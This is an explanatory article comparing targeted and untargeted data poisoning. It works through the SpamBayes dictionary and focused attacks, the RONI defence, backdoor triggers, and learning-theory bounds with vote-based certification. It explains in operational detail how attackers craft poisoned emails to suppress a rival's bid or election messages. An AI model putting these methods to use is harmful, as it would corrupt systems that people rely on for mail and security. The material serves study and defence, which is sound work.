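# Targeted and untargeted data poisoning: what each affects and how much planning each requires

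## What data poisoning is and what the attacker must decide before training

In data poisoning, an attacker adds, changes or relabels some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In untargeted poisoning, which many papers call "indiscriminate" or "availability" poisoning, the attacker wants the model to make more mistakes on inputs in general. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants mistakes only on a limited set of inputs, chosen before training, and is content for it to work normally on everything else. If that set contains only one input, the attack is called instance-targeted and the input is called the target input.

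To build such a model, developers collect examples, label each one ("spam", "not spam"), and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. They keep some labelled examples out of training and test the model on them afterwards. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy, and if that is high enough, the developers put the model into use. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, point out that collecting and labelling data in a controlled setting costs more than many organizations can afford, so they take data from the internet or from outside vendors, which gives an attacker an opportunity to tamper with it.

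Spam filters are an easy case because anyone can add to the training data by sending an email. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack in which a firm bidding for a contract tries to keep the customer from seeing a rival's bid. The customer retrains its filter periodically, perhaps every week, on the email its staff have received. The attacker sends the customer junk emails filled with words that the rival's bid will probably contain, such as the names of the rival, its products and its employees. These emails enter the training set labeled as spam. After the next retraining, the filter counts those words as evidence of spam and sends the real bid to the spam folder.

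The poison budget, η, is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. If the filter trains on 10,000 emails and the attacker wrote 100 of them, η is 1%. A clean-label poison is a poisoned example whose label looks correct to a human reader. The junk emails in the bid attack qualify, since a person would also label them spam. Researchers usually judge an untargeted attack by how far held-out accuracy falls at a given η. That figure is nearly useless for a targeted attack, so they report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the trained model gives the output the attacker wanted.

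### The order of events

A poisoning attack with a target input runs in this order:

1. The attacker chooses an aim, including the target input.
2. The attacker makes the poison and gets it into the training data.
3. The developer trains the model.
4. The target input arrives.
5. The model gets it wrong.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, wrote this order down as a game. The defender picks a learning procedure $H$. The attacker picks two procedures, $A_T$ for influencing the training data and $A_E$ for influencing the inputs that the model meets later. Then the game plays out:

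$$P_T \leftarrow A_T, \quad X \sim P_T, \quad f \leftarrow H(X), \quad P_E \leftarrow A_E(X, f), \quad E \sim P_E$$

The training set $X$ is drawn from the distribution $P_T$, and $f$ is the trained model. The sample $E$ of later inputs is drawn from $P_E$, and the defender's loss depends on the mistakes $f$ makes on $E$. The attacker's test-time procedure, $A_E$, takes $X$ and $f$ as input, so anything the attacker does at test time can depend on the finished model. The poisoning procedure, $A_T$, takes neither, so although the attacker may well know the learning algorithm, they have to commit to the poison before there is a trained model to examine.

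Premeditation is everything the attacker must know and decide before training so that the attack works later. In the bid attack, this includes choosing a victim, guessing the words of the bid, having some idea of when the filter retrains, and expecting the bid to arrive after that date.

Suppose the filter has retrained and the attacker learns that a third firm is also bidding. The poison doesn't contain that firm's name, so the attacker has to write new emails, send them, and wait for another retraining, by which time the customer may have signed. The need to know the test inputs in advance also arises outside spam filtering. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) treat this knowledge as a separate part of describing an attacker in their survey of the field, *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. They remark that earlier work had not made it explicit, although some attacks depend on it, and that an attack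 built for specific test inputs should not carry over to other inputs, even ones of the same class.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) shows why with a simple geometric model. A detector accepts as normal every point inside a ball of fixed radius, centred on the mean of the training data, and retrains on the points it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept a particular point $G$ outside the ball. The attacker does best by placing all the poison where the line from the centre to $G$ crosses the edge of the ball, because the detector still accepts points there and they pull the mean towards $G$ as hard as any accepted point can. Each retraining moves the ball a little, and the attacker then repeats the step. If the detector starts with $N$ honest points and the ball has to move by $D$ radii, the attacker needs at least $N(e^D - 1)$ poison points.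 The poison budget η must therefore be at least $1 - e^{-D}$, or about 63% for a move of one radius.

The attacker must choose $G$ at the start, because it sets the direction in which the poison pushes the ball. If the attacker later prefers a point on the opposite side, the ball has moved the wrong way and the old poison makes it harder to move back. The attacker also needs several rounds to move the centre by more than one radius, since no amount of poison added in a single round can move it further than that. The detector is deliberately naive, and in this model the attacker supplies every new training point, so the 63% figure should not be applied to real systems. The dependence on direction seems likely to hold in more realistic settings, because there is no reason to expect poison aimed at one point to help with an unrelated one.

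How hard it is to plan ahead depends largely on who writes the target input. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues also described a spammer who prepares a filter for a future advertising campaign. The spammer first sends harmless messages that contain the same words as the planned advertisement in a different order. A filter that only counts words cannot distinguish these messages from the advertisement. The main difficulty is making sure that the filter retrains on them before the campaign begins. The spammer writes the target input, so knows its exact wording, and also decides when to send it. The bidder controls neither the wording nor the timing, and at best has seen the rival's earlier bids and can count on a standard template.

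### Five attacks compared

Some poisoning attacks aim to harm more than one input but not all of them, and one related attack does not change the training data. The table compares the attacks by what the attacker must decide in advance.

| Attack | What the attacker fixes before training | Which inputs go wrong | What has to happen at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning | Access, timing, and poison that suits the data; no particular input | Inputs in general | Nothing |
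| Subpopulation attack | A description of a group of inputs | Inputs that fit the description, including ones the attacker has never seen | Nothing |
| Instance-targeted poisoning | The target input, or a good guess at it | That input | Nothing further from the attacker, but the input has to turn up |
| Backdoor | A trigger and the output that goes with it | Any input that contains the trigger | Someone puts the trigger into the input |
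| Evasion attack | Nothing | The inputs that the attacker alters | The attacker alters each input |

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack in the second row. *Fragile Giants* (2024) distinguishes it from targeted poisoning by what the attacker knows. A targeted attacker knows the precise set of target samples, while a subpopulation attacker knows only a distribution from which the victims will come. In the spam example, the attacker might aim at every email about a certain line of business. That would catch the third firm's bid along with the rival's, even if the attacker had never heard of the third firm. However, other people's emails on the subject would disappear too, and somebody may notice.

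A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the standard demonstration, as described by Cinà and colleagues, Gu and co-workers put a yellow sticker on some of the training images of a traffic-sign classifier and changed the labels of those images. The trained classifier then mistook a stop sign with the sticker for a speed-limit sign. The attacker had to choose the sticker before training, but not the stop sign that would carry it. This gives the attacker much more freedom than committing to a particular input, but the attacker must also add the trigger to the input at test time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), in its official terminology for attacks on machine learning, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training data and test data.

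Because of that requirement, a backdoor would suit the spammer, who writes the advertisement and can put any odd phrase into it, but not the bidder, whose rival writes the bid and won't include the bidder's trigger. The bidder could pick a trigger that the rival will use anyway, such as the rival's own name, but the attack would then again be a subpopulation attack on all mail that mentions the name. Jagielski and colleagues say the advantage of their subpopulation method is that it causes errors on naturally occurring inputs, which no one has to tamper with.

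In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and alters an input to a finished, unpoisoned model until the model gets it wrong, for instance by swapping the telltale words in a spam email for rarer synonyms. A sticker on a stop sign can be used for either evasion or a backdoor. An evasion attacker designs the sticker after training to exploit a weakness the model already has, whereas a backdoor attacker picks almost any sticker before training and uses poisoned data to create the weakness.

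Evasion therefore needs no premeditation in this sense, and an attacker who fails can soon try again with a different alteration. For an attacker who can do either, evasion is often easier than poisoning. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that attackers had evaded with simple cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimization. But evasion works only on inputs that the attacker can alter. An attacker in the bidder's position, who can reach the training data but not the target input, is left with poisoning.

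### The taxonomy of 2006 and two ambiguous words

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, in which Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along three axes. One axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter training through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not. Poisoning is causative and evasion is exploratory. A backdoor counts as causative even though it also involves test inputs. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) restates the scheme and defines causative attacks to include those that affect training data alone and those that affect both training and test data.

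The security violation axis separates integrity attacks, which get something harmful past the system, from availability attacks, which cause errors that make the system unusable. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks, on one point or a small set of points, to indiscriminate attacks on a very general class. Barreno and colleagues called specificity a continuous spectrum, so it can also include the subpopulation attacks that appeared fourteen years later. On these axes, the bid attack is causative, targeted, and aimed at availability.

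"Indiscriminate" had a wider meaning in that paper than it usually has today. There, an indiscriminate integrity attacker wants at least one intrusion to get through and does not care which, so the harm may be narrow. In most recent work on poisoning, an indiscriminate attack is one that lowers overall accuracy.

The meaning of "availability" has changed more than once. In 2006 an availability attack was one that caused so many false positives and false negatives that the system became effectively useless. Two years later Nelson and colleagues used the term for false positives, meaning legitimate emails that the filter blocks, and the 2010 version of the taxonomy also described a denial of service that usually results from false positives. This is why the bid attack, which hides a single email, could count as an availability attack. By 2017 the standard example was a general rise in error,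 as in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017). NIST now describes availability poisoning as typically an indiscriminate degradation of the model on all samples, and classifies targeted poisoning and backdoors as integrity attacks, so the bid attack now falls under integrity. Even the current meaning has exceptions. The survey by Cinà and colleagues mentions "sponge" poisoning, which attacks availability by slowing the model down without affecting its accuracy.

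"Targeted" is also ambiguous because it can refer to the input that the attacker wants misclassified or to the wrong label that the attacker wants it to receive. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) uses the second sense, so it calls an attack targeted if it drives all altered inputs towards one chosen class. *Wild Patterns* (2017) rejects that usage in a footnote because it invites confusion with the older sense, and uses a separate term, error specificity, for the choice of label. With only two labels, this choice hardly arises because each input has only one possible wrong label. With more labels, the attacker can fix the input without fixing the label, or the reverse. For example, an attacker who wants one particular photograph of a dog classified as anything except a dog has fixed only the input, while one who wants as many photographs as possible classified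 as parrots has fixed only the label. Only the first attack is targeted poisoning in the sense that matters for premeditation, though a backdoor or an instance-targeted attack will often fix a wrong label as well.

### What an untargeted attacker still has to plan

Untargeted poisoning also requires some planning. The attacker must get the poison into the data before training, know how examples get their labels, and know something about the data. For example, someone who wants to wreck a spam filter by associating ordinary words with spam must at least know which language the victim's correspondents write in, though Nelson and colleagues note that the attacker may know nothing more. More refined attacks require more knowledge. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which studies an older type of classifier, assumes the attacker knows both the learning algorithm and the training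 data. The paper acknowledges that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, and suggests that a real attacker could use a similar data set from the same source instead.

Untargeted poisoning is usually easier to detect than targeted poisoning, because developers test their models and would see a large fall in held-out accuracy. NIST observes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals availability poisoning. Cinà and colleagues write in their survey that an attack on accuracy is not feasible when a customer outsources all of the training to a firm that turns out to be malicious, since the customer would check the model and reject it. An untargeted attacker therefore has to plan for this check or count on the victim not running it.

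A targeted attacker can expect to pass the check, but Barreno and colleagues argued in 2006 that targeted attacks are more sensitive than untargeted ones to small shifts in the decision boundary, the line along which a classifier's answer changes. This is because a targeted attack's success depends on which side of the line a single point falls. They suggested adding some randomness to the boundary as a defence, though this would cause more ordinary errors.

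Both attackers have to plan for access and timing and know something about the data, but they have to foresee different things. The untargeted attacker needs to know the language of a company's email and its common words, which an outsider can find out at leisure and which will still be the same next month. The targeted attacker has to predict the wording and timing of a single email, such as a rival's bid. If the attacker guesses the wrong words, or the rival's bid arrives the day before the filter retrains, the customer reads it as usual.

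## The spam-filter experiment: one attack with little or much foreknowledge

The bid attack was half of an experiment in which Nelson and colleagues attacked the same spam filter twice, first as an outsider who knows only which language the victim reads, and then as someone who can guess some of the words in one future email. This seems to be the first direct comparison of untargeted and targeted poisoning on software that people used. The filter was SpamBayes, a free program with over 700,000 downloads at the time, which they chose partly because it relies on machine learning alone to classify email.

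The idea behind the attack was a few years old. Boing Boing (2004) reported a suggestion by the computer scientist Ed Felten that a big spammer could put a chosen word throughout his junk mail and wait for users to mark those messages as spam, so that their filters would block later messages containing the word. Felten's spammer needs to know one word, while Nelson's group measured how the damage changes with how much the attacker knows.

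### How the filter scores an email

SpamBayes breaks an email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each token a score from 0 (typical of legitimate email) to 1 (typical of spam). The raw score of a word $w$ is

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

where $N_S$ and $N_H$ count the spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ count the ones that contain $w$. In other words, the filter takes the share of spam emails that contain the word and divides it by the sum of that share and the corresponding share of legitimate emails.

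Suppose the filter trains on 2,500 spam and 2,500 legitimate emails, and the name of the rival bidder occurs in 50 of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Its raw score is 0. The attacker then sends 100 emails containing the name, and the filter trains on them as spam. It now has 2,600 spam emails, 100 of which contain the name, so

$$P_S(w) = \frac{100/2600}{100/2600 + 50/2500} \approx 0.66$$

The name used to be evidence that an email was legitimate and is now mild evidence that it is spam. The attack raises the scores of rarer words more. The same 100 attack emails would have raised the name's score to 0.99 if it had occurred in only one legitimate email, but to only 0.09 if it had occurred in 1,000.

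SpamBayes then pulls each raw score towards a default value $x$:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training emails that contain the word, and $s$ sets the weight of the default. The default prevents one or two emails from determining a word's score, but has little effect on the score of a word that occurs in 150 emails.

To judge a new email $E$, the filter takes the tokens whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores by Fisher's method, a standard way to pool many weak statistical tests:

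$$I(E) = \frac{1 + H(E) - S(E)}{2}, \qquad H(E) = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w} \log f(w)\Big)$$

The function $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of tokens used. $S(E)$ is $H(E)$ with $f(w)$ replaced by $1-f(w)$. If nearly all the token scores are close to 1, $H$ is close to 1, $S$ is close to 0, and the email's score $I$ is close to 1. By default, the filter labels an email legitimate if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Some mail programs put unsure emails in a second junk folder that users check only occasionally, so Nelson and colleagues count a legitimate email marked unsure as nearly as bad as one marked spam.

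In the example, if we ignore the pull towards the default, the rival's name stops counting in the bid's favour after 34 attack emails, when its score passes 0.4. It starts to count against the bid after 78.

### Two attacks from one objective

Both attacks are solutions to the same problem. The attacker writes an email $a$, which the victim adds to the training set as spam. The victim then receives a legitimate email $m$. The attacker doesn't know $m$ but has beliefs about it, which we can write as a distribution $p$ giving the probability that each word appears. The attacker wants to maximise the expected spam score of $m$:

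$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p}\left[I_a(m)\right]$$

where $I_a$ is the score from a filter that has trained on $a$.

This is easy to solve because, in SpamBayes, putting a word into the attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of an email that contains it. Adding a word to $a$ therefore may help the attack and never hurts it, so the attacker should include every word that $m$ might contain.

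An attacker who knows nothing about $m$ should include every possible word. That email is impossible to write because it would need every name, number and misspelling, but an English dictionary is a rough substitute. Sending one is called the dictionary attack, and it is untargeted because it raises the scores of words that occur in all sorts of email. In the focused attack, the attacker knows the text of $m$, gives its words a probability of 1 and all others 0, and needs to send only those words. An attacker with partial knowledge, such as the jargon of the victim's trade, could send a shorter dictionary based on that knowledge.

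In this model, knowing the target doesn't make the attack stronger. The email with every possible word is also optimal for the informed attacker, and knowing the target only lets the attacker shorten it. In practice, an informed attacker can also include words that no dictionary contains, such as the names of people and products. These words are often rare, so their scores are easy to change. Nelson (2010) points out in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that a given rare word is unlikely to appear in the victim's next email, so an uninformed attacker can't exploit rare words as well.

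Nelson also notes that the attacks are optimal only for a relaxed version of the problem, because in unusual cases adding a word does not raise the email's score. A wrong guess also slightly weakens the attack, because every attack email increases $N_S$, which lowers the scores of words that the attacker leaves out. A word found in 50 spam and 50 legitimate emails would fall from 0.50 to 0.49 after 100 attack emails that omit it.

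### What the dictionary attack did

Nelson and colleagues used a research collection of 92,189 emails, made up of mail from the energy company Enron and added spam. They filled an inbox with 10,000 of these, half of them spam, and tested the filter on emails kept out of training. The attack emails came in three versions. The first simulated the ideal attack, with every possible token. The second contained the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary, and the third contained the 90,000 most frequent words in a set of posts to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

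With 101 attack emails, 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate email. The Aspell version did less damage and the ideal version did much more. A user who loses a third of their legitimate email will probably switch the filter off, which lets the spam through.

The 1% figure is a little misleading because each attack email was enormous. At 2%, the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original data set, and the Aspell emails 7 times as many. At 1% the ratios would be about half that, so the attacker supplied roughly three quarters of all the tokens the filter trained on. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a defender can notice the number of messages more easily than the number of tokens. However, an email of 90,000 different words would also be easy to notice.

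Even the dictionary attack works better with some knowledge. According to Nelson, only about 16,100 of the Aspell words occur in the email collection, compared with 26,600 of the Usenet words. He also found that the 25,000 most common Usenet words alone did more damage than the Aspell list, which is four times as long. Knowing how people write online therefore helps an attacker more than a longer list does, and anyone can learn this from public posts without knowing who the victim is.

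### What the focused attack did

For the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues randomly chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and used an inbox of 5,000 emails, half of them spam. They modelled partial knowledge by letting the attacker guess each word of the target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

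The paper describes the 300 attack emails as 16% of the original training set of 5,000, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, repeats the 16% for an inbox of 10,000, where 300 would be 3%. The count of 300 is the safer figure to use because it is the same in both sources.

Barreno also reports a rerun with much stronger results. Averaged over 200 runs, an attacker who knew half of a target's words changed the classification of every target, and the filter sent 75% of them to spam. With 100 attack emails, the filter misclassified nearly all the targets, compared with 32% in the earlier experiment. The rerun's larger inbox can't explain the difference, since more legitimate email should make the attack harder. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in both experiments the attack worked better when the attacker knew more.

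The same Berkeley group published further tests in 2010 that ran both attacks under the same conditions, with inboxes of about 1,000 emails and an η of 1%, or about ten attack emails. In the table, the dictionary rows give shares of all legitimate test emails, and the focused rows give shares of 35 target emails.

| Attack | Still classified as legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, Aspell words | 66% | 23% | 12% |
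| Dictionary, Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Dictionary, every token (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
| Focused, 10% of words known | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Focused, 30% known | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| Focused, 50% known | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| Focused, 90% known | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Focused, all known | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who knows only 10% of the target's words would do better with the Usenet list, which diverts about half of all legitimate email and so has about an even chance of catching the bid. At 30%, the focused attack is more likely than the Usenet list to keep the bid out of the inbox, but when it succeeds, the bid nearly always goes to the "unsure" folder, where the customer may well look. The attacker has to know most of the bid's words to get it into the spam folder reliably. With that much knowledge, the focused attack does to one email about what the ideal dictionary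 attack does to all email, as expected from the derivation.

### The RONI defence

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each email before training on it. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a small filter twice, once with the email and once without it, and compares the two versions on a quiz set of emails with known labels. If the email makes the filter noticeably worse, RONI keeps it out of the training set.

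In the first trial, the researchers trained each small filter on 20 emails, tested it on 50, and averaged the results over five random draws. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam. But RONI failed to distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam.

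The difference comes from the quiz set, which contains only emails that the victim already has. A dictionary email raises the scores of words in nearly all of those emails, so the harm shows up immediately. A focused email is aimed at a message that hasn't arrived yet, so the poisoned filter does as well on the quiz as the clean one unless the quiz emails share many words with that message.

The 2010 tests, which used a quiz of 100 emails, showed the same pattern in more detail. RONI again rejected every dictionary email, and the filter went back to classifying 95% of legitimate email correctly. RONI rejected only 7% of focused attack emails when the attacker knew 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Better-informed attackers are easier to catch, probably because attack emails that contain more of the target's words also overlap more with other people's email.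 Even so, the filter marked 79% of the targets as spam or unsure when the attacker knew every word. RONI also wrongly rejected about 3% of harmless email and made training roughly a hundred times slower.

A customer who expects bids could add last year's bids to the quiz set, which might well help. But the customer would have to guess which future emails an attacker wants to suppress, so the defence would need foreknowledge too.

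The group also tried resetting the filter's two cut-offs after each training run, using the scores of held-out emails. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate email together, so moving the cut-offs can undo some of the damage. With this change, no legitimate email went to spam, but the filter marked almost all real spam as unsure, even at an η of 1%. The defence seems unlikely to help against a focused attack, which raises one email's score relative to the rest.

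### How far the results carry

SpamBayes counts words and treats each as separate evidence. The derivation relies on this when it assumes that poisoning one word doesn't affect the others. In a neural network, the same internal numbers contribute to many outputs, so adding more to the poison could easily interfere with the effect the attacker wants.

The samples are also small. With 20 or 35 targets, a single email shifts the result by three to five percentage points. The simulated attacker guesses words at random, whereas a real bidder would probably get the rival's name and the standard phrases right and the price wrong. Because the researchers put the poison straight into the training set, the experiment measures how much knowing an email's words helps the attacker, but not how hard it is to get the timing right.

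The assumption that attack emails always enter training as spam limits the attacker, because it rules out attacks that train the filter to treat features of spam as legitimate. Nelson calls one such attack pseudospam. The spammer sends harmless text, such as newspaper articles, under the headers of their usual spam. If the user doesn't mark these emails as spam, the filter learns to associate those headers with legitimate email and lets the spammer's later advertisements through. Nelson considers this less plausible than the other two attacks, since it relies on careless users.

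### Later tests and replies

Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, tried a focused attack on a different filter, Bogofilter. Their targets were emails from Helios, an online voting system that emails each voter a password they need to vote. The attacker doesn't know the password but can predict most of the wording, because Helios generates its emails from templates. The researchers made 50 attack emails by alternating words from genuine Helios emails with words from typical spam. After training the filter on each attack email, they checked how it scored 12 genuine emails from four invented elections. In some cases, fewer than 50 attack emails pushed a genuine email above the filter's 99% spam threshold, even when the filter had already been trained on the full Enron collection. This was a feasibility test on one filter, and it assumed that the victim marks every attack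 email as spam, but it showed that the attack can work with realistic partial knowledge instead of random guesses.

Defences against the dictionary attack have also improved. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) simulates an attacker who fills emails of ordinary length with words typical of legitimate email, so that no single message looks oversized. A standard word-count filter lost accuracy rapidly as the attack grew. The paper's defence divides spam into two groups. Almost all the poison ended up in the second group, and this kept accuracy at around 90%. It is less clear that this defence would isolate a few dozen focused emails padded with ordinary spam. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes focused attacks as a persistent challenge, but it cites the 2008 experiment for this and offers no new test.

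Spammers may not have been interested in such attacks. Justin Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, wrote that similar attacks had been public for four years and that he had not seen spammers use them. He suggested adopting RONI against the less targeted attack and limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message. A token limit would weaken the dictionary attack but do little against focused emails, which are about as long as ordinary ones. Nelson, however, reproduces some real emails that are full of rare words and advertise nothing, which he considers suspiciously similar to dictionary or focused attacks. They may equally have been clumsy attempts to get past a filter, since nobody can tell the sender's purpose from the text.

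Many filters are also less exposed than SpamBayes because they don't rely on word counts alone. SpamAssassin, for example, uses a similar learner as one component among several, and Barreno expects the overall effect on it to be small. Users can also whitelist an address, which overrides the other tests. Large email providers, however, may train one filter on spam reports from all their users. An attacker could open an account, send the poison to themselves and report it as spam, and the shared filter might then block real election emails to everyone. Jonker and colleagues did not dare to try their attack on Gmail because of this risk.

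## Mathematical results on what knowing the test input is worth

In the spam-filter model, knowing the target email did not make the attack stronger, because one attack email could contain every word in the language. Most training examples affect a narrower range of inputs. A labelled photograph of a dog, for example, mainly affects how a model treats similar photographs. An attacker with a limited number of examples therefore has to choose which inputs to affect, and knowing the test input helps. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from examples, can be used to calculate how much this helps.

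### Two risks

Let $S$ be an honest training set of $n$ examples. The attacker may replace up to $\eta n$ of them, and $B_\eta(S)$ is the collection of all the training sets that can result. Let $f_{S'}$ be the model that a learner, meaning a learning algorithm, produces from the poisoned set $S'$. An untargeted attacker picks $S'$ before the test input $x$ and its correct label $y$ arrive:

$$R_{\text{untargeted}} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\max_{S' \in B_\eta(S)} \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f_{S'}(x) \neq y\big]\Big]$$

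A targeted attacker learns $x$ and $y$ first and then picks $S'$:

$$R_{\text{targeted}} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{S' \in B_\eta(S)} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{S'}(x) \neq y\big]\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses the second formula to define error under attack.

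The targeted risk is never smaller than the untargeted one, because a targeted attacker can always ignore $x$ and use the poisoned set the untargeted attacker would have picked. Mathematically, an average of maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. Suppose that only two emails can arrive, with equal probability, and that the attacker has enough poison to spoil the filter's answer on either one but not on both. The untargeted risk is then 50%, and the targeted risk is 100% because the attacker can choose the poison for whichever email will arrive.

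A targeted risk of 50% means that an attacker who aimed at a randomly chosen input would succeed half the time, using a different poisoned training set for each input. No single trained model has to make all of those mistakes, so the figure does not mean that a model gets half of its inputs wrong.

### Fifty coins

The gap between the two risks depends on how many separate facts the learner must pick up from the data. The standard measure of this is the VC dimension, $d$, of the set of rules that the learner chooses from. It is the largest number of inputs that those rules can label in every possible combination. Straight lines in a plane, for example, can label three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

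Another example uses 50 coins, each of which always lands on the same side. The input is the number of the coin and the label is heads or tails. Any combination of sides is possible, so $d$ is 50. The training set has 10,000 tosses, 200 for each coin, and the attacker can alter 100 of them (1%).

An attacker who knows that the next toss will be of coin 7 alters 100 of its 200 examples, leaving 100 heads and 100 tails in the training set. The attacker could have produced this record from either kind of coin, so the learner can only guess, with an error of 50%. An attacker who doesn't know which coin comes next can still spoil only one. That coin comes up one time in 50, and the learner then guesses wrong half the time, so the overall error is 1%.

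Partial knowledge gives results in between. If the attacker has narrowed the next toss to five equally likely coins, the best attack still spoils just one of them, and the error is 10%. If the attacker uses the whole budget on coin 7 but coin 8 comes up, the learner gets it right. The 50-fold advantage comes from concentrating the budget on one coin. An $\eta$ of 1% of all the data is 50% of the data about one coin, and in general a budget of $\eta$ is a share $d\eta$ of the targeted coin's examples.

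### The general bounds

For an untargeted attacker, the damage is of order $\eta$ regardless of $d$. Suppose that some rule in the set is always right, and that the learner picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the poisoned data. The true rule errs only on examples that the attacker changed, so it makes at most $\eta n$ mistakes on the poisoned data, and the chosen rule makes no more than that. On the honest data, the chosen rule can be wrong on at most $\eta n$ examples that the attacker left unchanged, plus the $\eta n$ that the attacker replaced. With enough training data, its error on new inputs is therefore at most slightly above $2\eta$.

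No learner can do much better than this in the worst case. If two rules disagree on a share $2\eta$ of inputs, the attacker can relabel half of the training examples on which they disagree, so that the poisoned data look the same whichever rule is true. Every answer the learner gives on those inputs is wrong under one rule or the other, so its error is at least $\eta$ under at least one of them. Kearns and Li, and later Bshouty and colleagues, studied this untargeted problem under the names "malicious" and "nasty" noise.

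Hanneke and colleagues proved that the best achievable error against a targeted attacker is of order $d\eta$. The evenly balanced coins above are not the hardest case, because if η were 0.1%, the attacker could alter only ten tosses, too few to matter for a coin with 200. The proof gets a lower bound for small budgets by using one common coin and many rare ones that each have probability $\eta/2$.

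With $d = 50$ and η at 0.1%, each of the 49 rare coins appears about five times in 10,000 tosses. An attacker who knows that a particular rare coin comes next can change all five of its examples to heads or all five to tails. The attacker can then always make a learner that follows those examples predict wrongly. A learner that ignores them is still wrong half the time, because nothing else in the data reveals how that coin lands. Rare coins make up 2.45% of tosses, so every learner has an error of at least about 1.2% against this attacker. An untargeted attacker with ten alterations can outvote the honest examples of only three rare coins with five examples each, which adds about 0.15 percentage points to the error of a learner that takes majority votes.

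These bounds describe how the damage grows but are poor guides to its size. Hanneke and colleagues proved that the error need not exceed $42\,d\eta$, and that in the worst case it is at least $d\eta/32$ or 1%, whichever is smaller. The constants differ by a factor of more than 1,300. With $d = 50$, the upper bound is below the 50% error of random guessing only if η is under 0.024%, or about two poisoned examples in 10,000. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, and they list closing the gap as an open problem.

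### Splitting the data and voting

The proof of the upper bound uses a learner that developers can also use as a defence. Levine and Feizi proposed a practical version called Deep Partition Aggregation. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and combines their predictions by vote.

Suppose that 1,000 models vote on an email, with 700 for "spam" and 300 for "legitimate". Each email that an attacker adds to the training data goes into only one model's part, so it can change at most one vote. After 199 changed votes, "spam" still wins by 501 to 499. The developer can therefore certify that if up to 199 of the training emails were poison, the answer would have been the same without them, even if the attacker had aimed them all at this email. In general, the certified number is one less than half the winning margin.

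The attacker must not be able to disturb many parts at once, for instance by reordering the examples. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, therefore assign each example to a part using a hash function, which computes a number from the example's content. An altered example may then move from one part to another, so it can affect two votes instead of one.

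Splitting the training data into more parts allows larger certificates but leaves each model with less data. With 1,000 parts, even a unanimous vote certifies a prediction against at most 499 added examples. If the training set has 10,000 emails, each model learns from only ten. With a million emails, each model gets 1,000, but 199 poisoned emails are only 0.02% of the data. Several groups later replaced the fixed parts with random subsamples. Gao and colleagues point out that these practical methods depend on large voting margins, which developers can check only after training.

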